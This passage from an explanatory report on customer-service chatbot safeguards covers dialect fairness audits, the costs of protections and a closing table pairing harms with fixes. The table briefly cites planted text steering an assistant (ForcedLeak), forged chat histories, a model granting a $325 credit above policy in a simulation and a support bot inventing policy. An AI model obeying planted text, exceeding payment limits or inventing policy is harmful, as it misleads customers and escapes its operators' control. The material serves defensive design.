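Larkfield therefore needs audits that compare outcomes. It could send the same questions in several dialects and record which get a correct answer, a refund or a transfer to a person, and which the filter blocks. It should repeat the audit whenever the model, instructions or filters change. This includes adding a fairness instruction, since these instructions narrowed the gaps in some lending models and widened them in others.

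Small audits can easily mislead. Suppose that in 100 pairs of questions, the chatbot fails only the dialect version in four pairs and only the standard version in one. If both versions were equally hard, a split at least that uneven would still occur in 37.5% of audits with five such failures. If 1,000 pairs produced a split of 40 to 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in 40,000 audits with 50 such failures.

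Auditors should compare the reasons a chatbot gives as well as its decisions. If it refuses two identical refund requests but tells one customer that the 30-day limit has passed and the other only that it can't help, it has treated them differently despite making the same decision. Mistral 7B's refusals in the mortgage audit had the same fault.

An audit finds a problem but doesn't fix it. Amazon would still have to train Rufus on questions that omit "is", and a landlord who instructed a chatbot to reject voucher holders would still have to change the instructions.

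### What safeguards cost

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computing. No single kind of defence did well on all four of security, coverage, cost and ease of scaling. Customers won't notice the delay from a fast filter, but a refund that needs an employee's approval may have to wait until after the weekend.

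Identity checks also lock out honest people. A customer who has lost her phone and her old email address is hard to tell apart from a thief. Larkfield could offer her limited help, such as telling her whether the order has shipped, while requiring stronger proof to change the address. Without that proof, she still couldn't redirect a parcel on its way to her old house.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that human reviewers may approve unsafe actions when they are tired or overloaded, though they don't give a figure for how often this happens. If one Larkfield employee has to review 300 refund requests in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. If code pays the small, clearly valid ones and sends her only 20, she has 24 minutes for each and a better chance of spotting a false story.

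It is fairer to compare chatbots with the human service customers actually had, which was rarely ideal. A persuasive caller can also talk an employee into granting access to someone else's account, and many customers never reach an employee, as some locked-out Instagram users found. Switching off a faulty recovery tool protects accounts from strangers, but without enough staff to replace it, honest users lose one way to get back into their own accounts.

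OpenAI adds that people may turn to less controlled tools if safeguards make legitimate work too hard. This is a reason to put the strictest checks on the few actions that can do serious damage, and to let Nadia ask whether her trimmer is waterproof without entering a second code.

### Matching causes to safeguards

More than one safeguard could have prevented several of these cases. The table gives the one that relies least on the model's judgment.

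| Cause of harm | Case | Safeguard that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing identity check | Instagram takeovers | Code that sends reset links only to the address on file |
| Public agent with access to everyone's records | Zenity's replica of McKinsey's email agent | No ability to email anyone outside the company |
| Planted text that steers an employee's assistant | ForcedLeak at Salesforce | No access to other leads while reading text from a public form |
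| Forged conversation history | Website chatbot plugins | History stored on the server or signed |
| Chatbot reply that runs as code | Lenovo's Lena | Encoding replies before displaying them |
| Unenforced limits on topics | Gap's chatbot | Topic limits in software, tested before launch |
| Payment above the policy limit | Gemini 3 Pro's $325 credit in a simulation | A $100 cap in the payment tool |
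| Invented company policy | Cursor's support bot | Policy answers restricted to approved text |
| Exposed store of conversations | Chat & Ask AI | A database rule limiting users to their own chats |
| Poor understanding of a dialect | Amazon's Rufus | Dialect tests before launch, with the failures corrected |
| Discriminatory instructions from the operator | Harbor's leasing chatbot, as alleged | Legal review of the instructions before launch |
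| Biased recommendation to staff | Llama 3.1 8B in the mortgage audit | Leaving the neighbourhood's racial makeup out of the application |
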